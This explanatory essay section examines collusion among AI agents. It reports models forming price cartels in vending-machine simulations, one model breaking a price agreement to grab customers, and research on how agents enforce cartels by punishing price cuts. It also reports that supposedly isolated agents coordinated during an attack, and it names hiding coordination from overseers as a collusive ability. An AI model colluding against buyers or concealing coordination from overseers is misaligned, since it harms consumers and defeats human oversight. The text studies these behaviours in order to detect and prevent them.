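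Firms can also divide a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to supply. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that when each of two firms could make one of two products more cheaply, they specialised almost completely in all ten reported runs. Some specialisation saves costs, but near-complete specialisation leaves buyers of each product with little choice of seller.

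### Cartels among vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run competing vending machines in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel there. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. The improvement did not carry over to Claude Fable 5, which was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

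Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the simulation in July 2026 and could email each other under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks for $1.50. In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed to collude, but the agreement wasn't binding, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

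### What counts as evidence of collusion

Prices can be high because sellers are colluding or because they haven't learned to compete. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study in which learning algorithms raised prices by restricting output, and did so even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Such algorithms cannot punish a price cut, so their prices were probably high because they had failed to learn to compete.

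Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly:

1. They copy a running market, including the sellers' histories and all future random draws.
2. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for one round.
3. They compare the rival's later prices in the two markets.
4. They conclude that the sellers are enforcing high prices if the rival cuts its price by more than a seller maximising its current profit would, and the forced cut doesn't pay.

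Q-learners in Calvano's market passed this test by punishing price cuts. When one seller cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money. But of nine language models that set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, yet reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

Another check is to multiply all costs and prices by ten. This shouldn't matter to a seller that understands the market, but it changed the relative prices in six of seven tests. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, Qwen3-8B's price fell from 1.86 to 0.98, apparently because the model was responding to the size of the numbers.

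Models' statements about strategy are weaker evidence, and so are prices that move together. Several models wrote about price wars they never waged. Fish and colleagues found that sellers' prices tended to follow their rivals' earlier prices, which is consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to consider only current profit, and such a model has no reason to punish anyone. This weakens the case that the GPT-4 sellers were enforcing a cartel, though not the finding that their prices were high.

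Buyers pay the high price whether the agents misread the market or form a profitable cartel. The remedies differ because an owner has a reason to fix an agent that loses money by misreading the market, but not one that profits from a cartel.

### Does learning to cooperate teach agents to collude?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A cartel faces the same problem as any cooperating group, because each member can gain by defecting.
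2. The abilities that hold a useful agreement together can therefore hold a cartel together.
3. Agents that learn these abilities where cooperation is harmless will also use them where outsiders pay.
4. Agents will meet opportunities to collude that neither their goals nor outside rules prevent them from taking.

The sellers' payoffs in the pricing example form a Prisoner's Dilemma, which supports the first premise. Tran and Yu provide evidence for the second. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and then paired it with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run against each rival.

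| Rival in training | Profit of two copies, relative to competition | Response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's last price | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| Often undercuts the model | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | No |

The model in the first row had learned to avoid being punished, but not to punish others. The model in the second row had learned tit-for-tat and used it to enforce a cartel with a copy of itself. But the effect was fragile. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs that enforced high prices, and price cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

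The third premise is less certain. Tran and Yu trained and tested their models in the same market, so their result doesn't show that tit-for-tat learned in a harmless game would carry over to pricing. When they forced the model to practise price wars, it later waged them mostly in situations like those in training. By contrast, the cooperative training that Hsing and colleagues gave their seed agent carried over to new stories. It is unknown whether this training would also have made the agent better at fixing prices.

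Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the model and its instructions, as the differences between the vending-machine models show. Agents can also coordinate harmfully outside markets. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated during the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The argument gives good reason to test cooperative agents for collusion, but it doesn't show that all cooperative training increases it. Tewolde describes ongoing work on whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against third parties.

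### Which abilities serve which end

Some abilities are about equally useful for beneficial cooperation and for collusion. Agents need to detect and punish defection to protect a shared fishery, and a cartel needs to do the same to stop its members from undercutting each other. Both groups also benefit from being able to make credible commitments, communicate privately, predict a partner's behaviour and agree on how to divide gains.

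Other abilities, such as estimating an agreement's effects on outsiders, explaining it to them accurately and refusing to join a harmful one, mainly help prevent harm. A cartel could still misuse them, for example by estimating buyers' losses to find a price that won't attract attention. The ability to hide coordination from an overseer mainly serves collusion. A useful agreement rarely depends on deceiving the people responsible for checking it, though firms may have good reasons to keep information from competitors.

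Developers could therefore teach reciprocity together with attention to outsiders, and test separately for concealment.

### Making cooperation depend on its effects

An agent's concern for others can cover outsiders as well as its partners. Suppose a seller counts each dollar its rival gains or loses as 50 cents of its own. If both charge $3, undercutting would earn the seller $10 and cost its rival $30. The seller values this change at −$5 ($10 − $15), so it keeps its price high. If the seller gives buyers' money the same weight, their $30 gain cancels the rival's loss, and the seller undercuts. Concern limited to the agents in the game can thus support a cartel, and extending that concern to buyers can break it.

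This requires the seller to know how its price affects buyers. It can see what they pay, but not how much more they would have paid or what the people it priced out have lost.

The mechanism could instead require outsiders to approve an agreement. An agent representing the buyers would reject the $3 price unless the sellers paid at least $30 in compensation, which is more than the $20 the sellers would gain. But if two firms could save $20 by sharing deliveries, and the resulting delays cost buyers $5, the firms could compensate the buyers and go ahead. The buyers need a right to refuse, because otherwise the sellers could threaten to collude and demand more than $20 from them to keep prices low. But a veto can't stop sellers from raising prices without proposing an agreement.

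A third option is to keep some agents as rivals. In the example, two sellers can sustain the $3 price if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. The threshold rises to 75 percent with three sellers and 83 percent with four, because each gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit. If one seller always charged $2, it would take all the buyers, and the others would earn nothing by charging $3.

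Using different models may also reduce collusion. Tran and Yu cite a 2026 study in which language models colluded less when they differed. But when Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, so differences alone are not enough. A platform that wants a rival to stay independent may therefore have to monitor it or require it to compete.

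### Rules for how agents promote cooperation

Cooperation can also harm members of the group if someone manipulates them into it. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated a network of 80 agents that a language model tried to influence. Every ten steps, a selection program chose one of six possible campaigns, some of them deliberately manipulative. The researchers compared three ways of choosing:

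| Selection rule | Cooperation | Autonomy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever should raise cooperation most | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Ban fear, misleading claims and very intense campaigns | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.733 |
| Apply the same bans, penalise pressure and weaken the campaign's effect | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.741 |

Without rules, the program chose fear-based campaigns all ten times. The strictest rules lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points and raised autonomy by about 12. The combined score multiplies cooperation and autonomy by measures of honesty and fairness, so weighting them differently could change the ranking. The simple bans achieved most of the improvement, and the strictest rules' small lead over them was not statistically significant.

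This trade-off is partly a product of the model's equations. The 80 agents followed a formula, rather than being language models, and in that formula exposure to campaigns makes cooperation more likely. De Curtò and de Zarzà calculate autonomy as 1 minus a multiple of the same exposure, adjusted for how easily each agent is influenced. More exposure therefore raises cooperation and lowers autonomy by definition. The experiment shows how rules could limit manipulative campaigns, but we can't infer from its figures how much cooperation real agents would lose under such rules.
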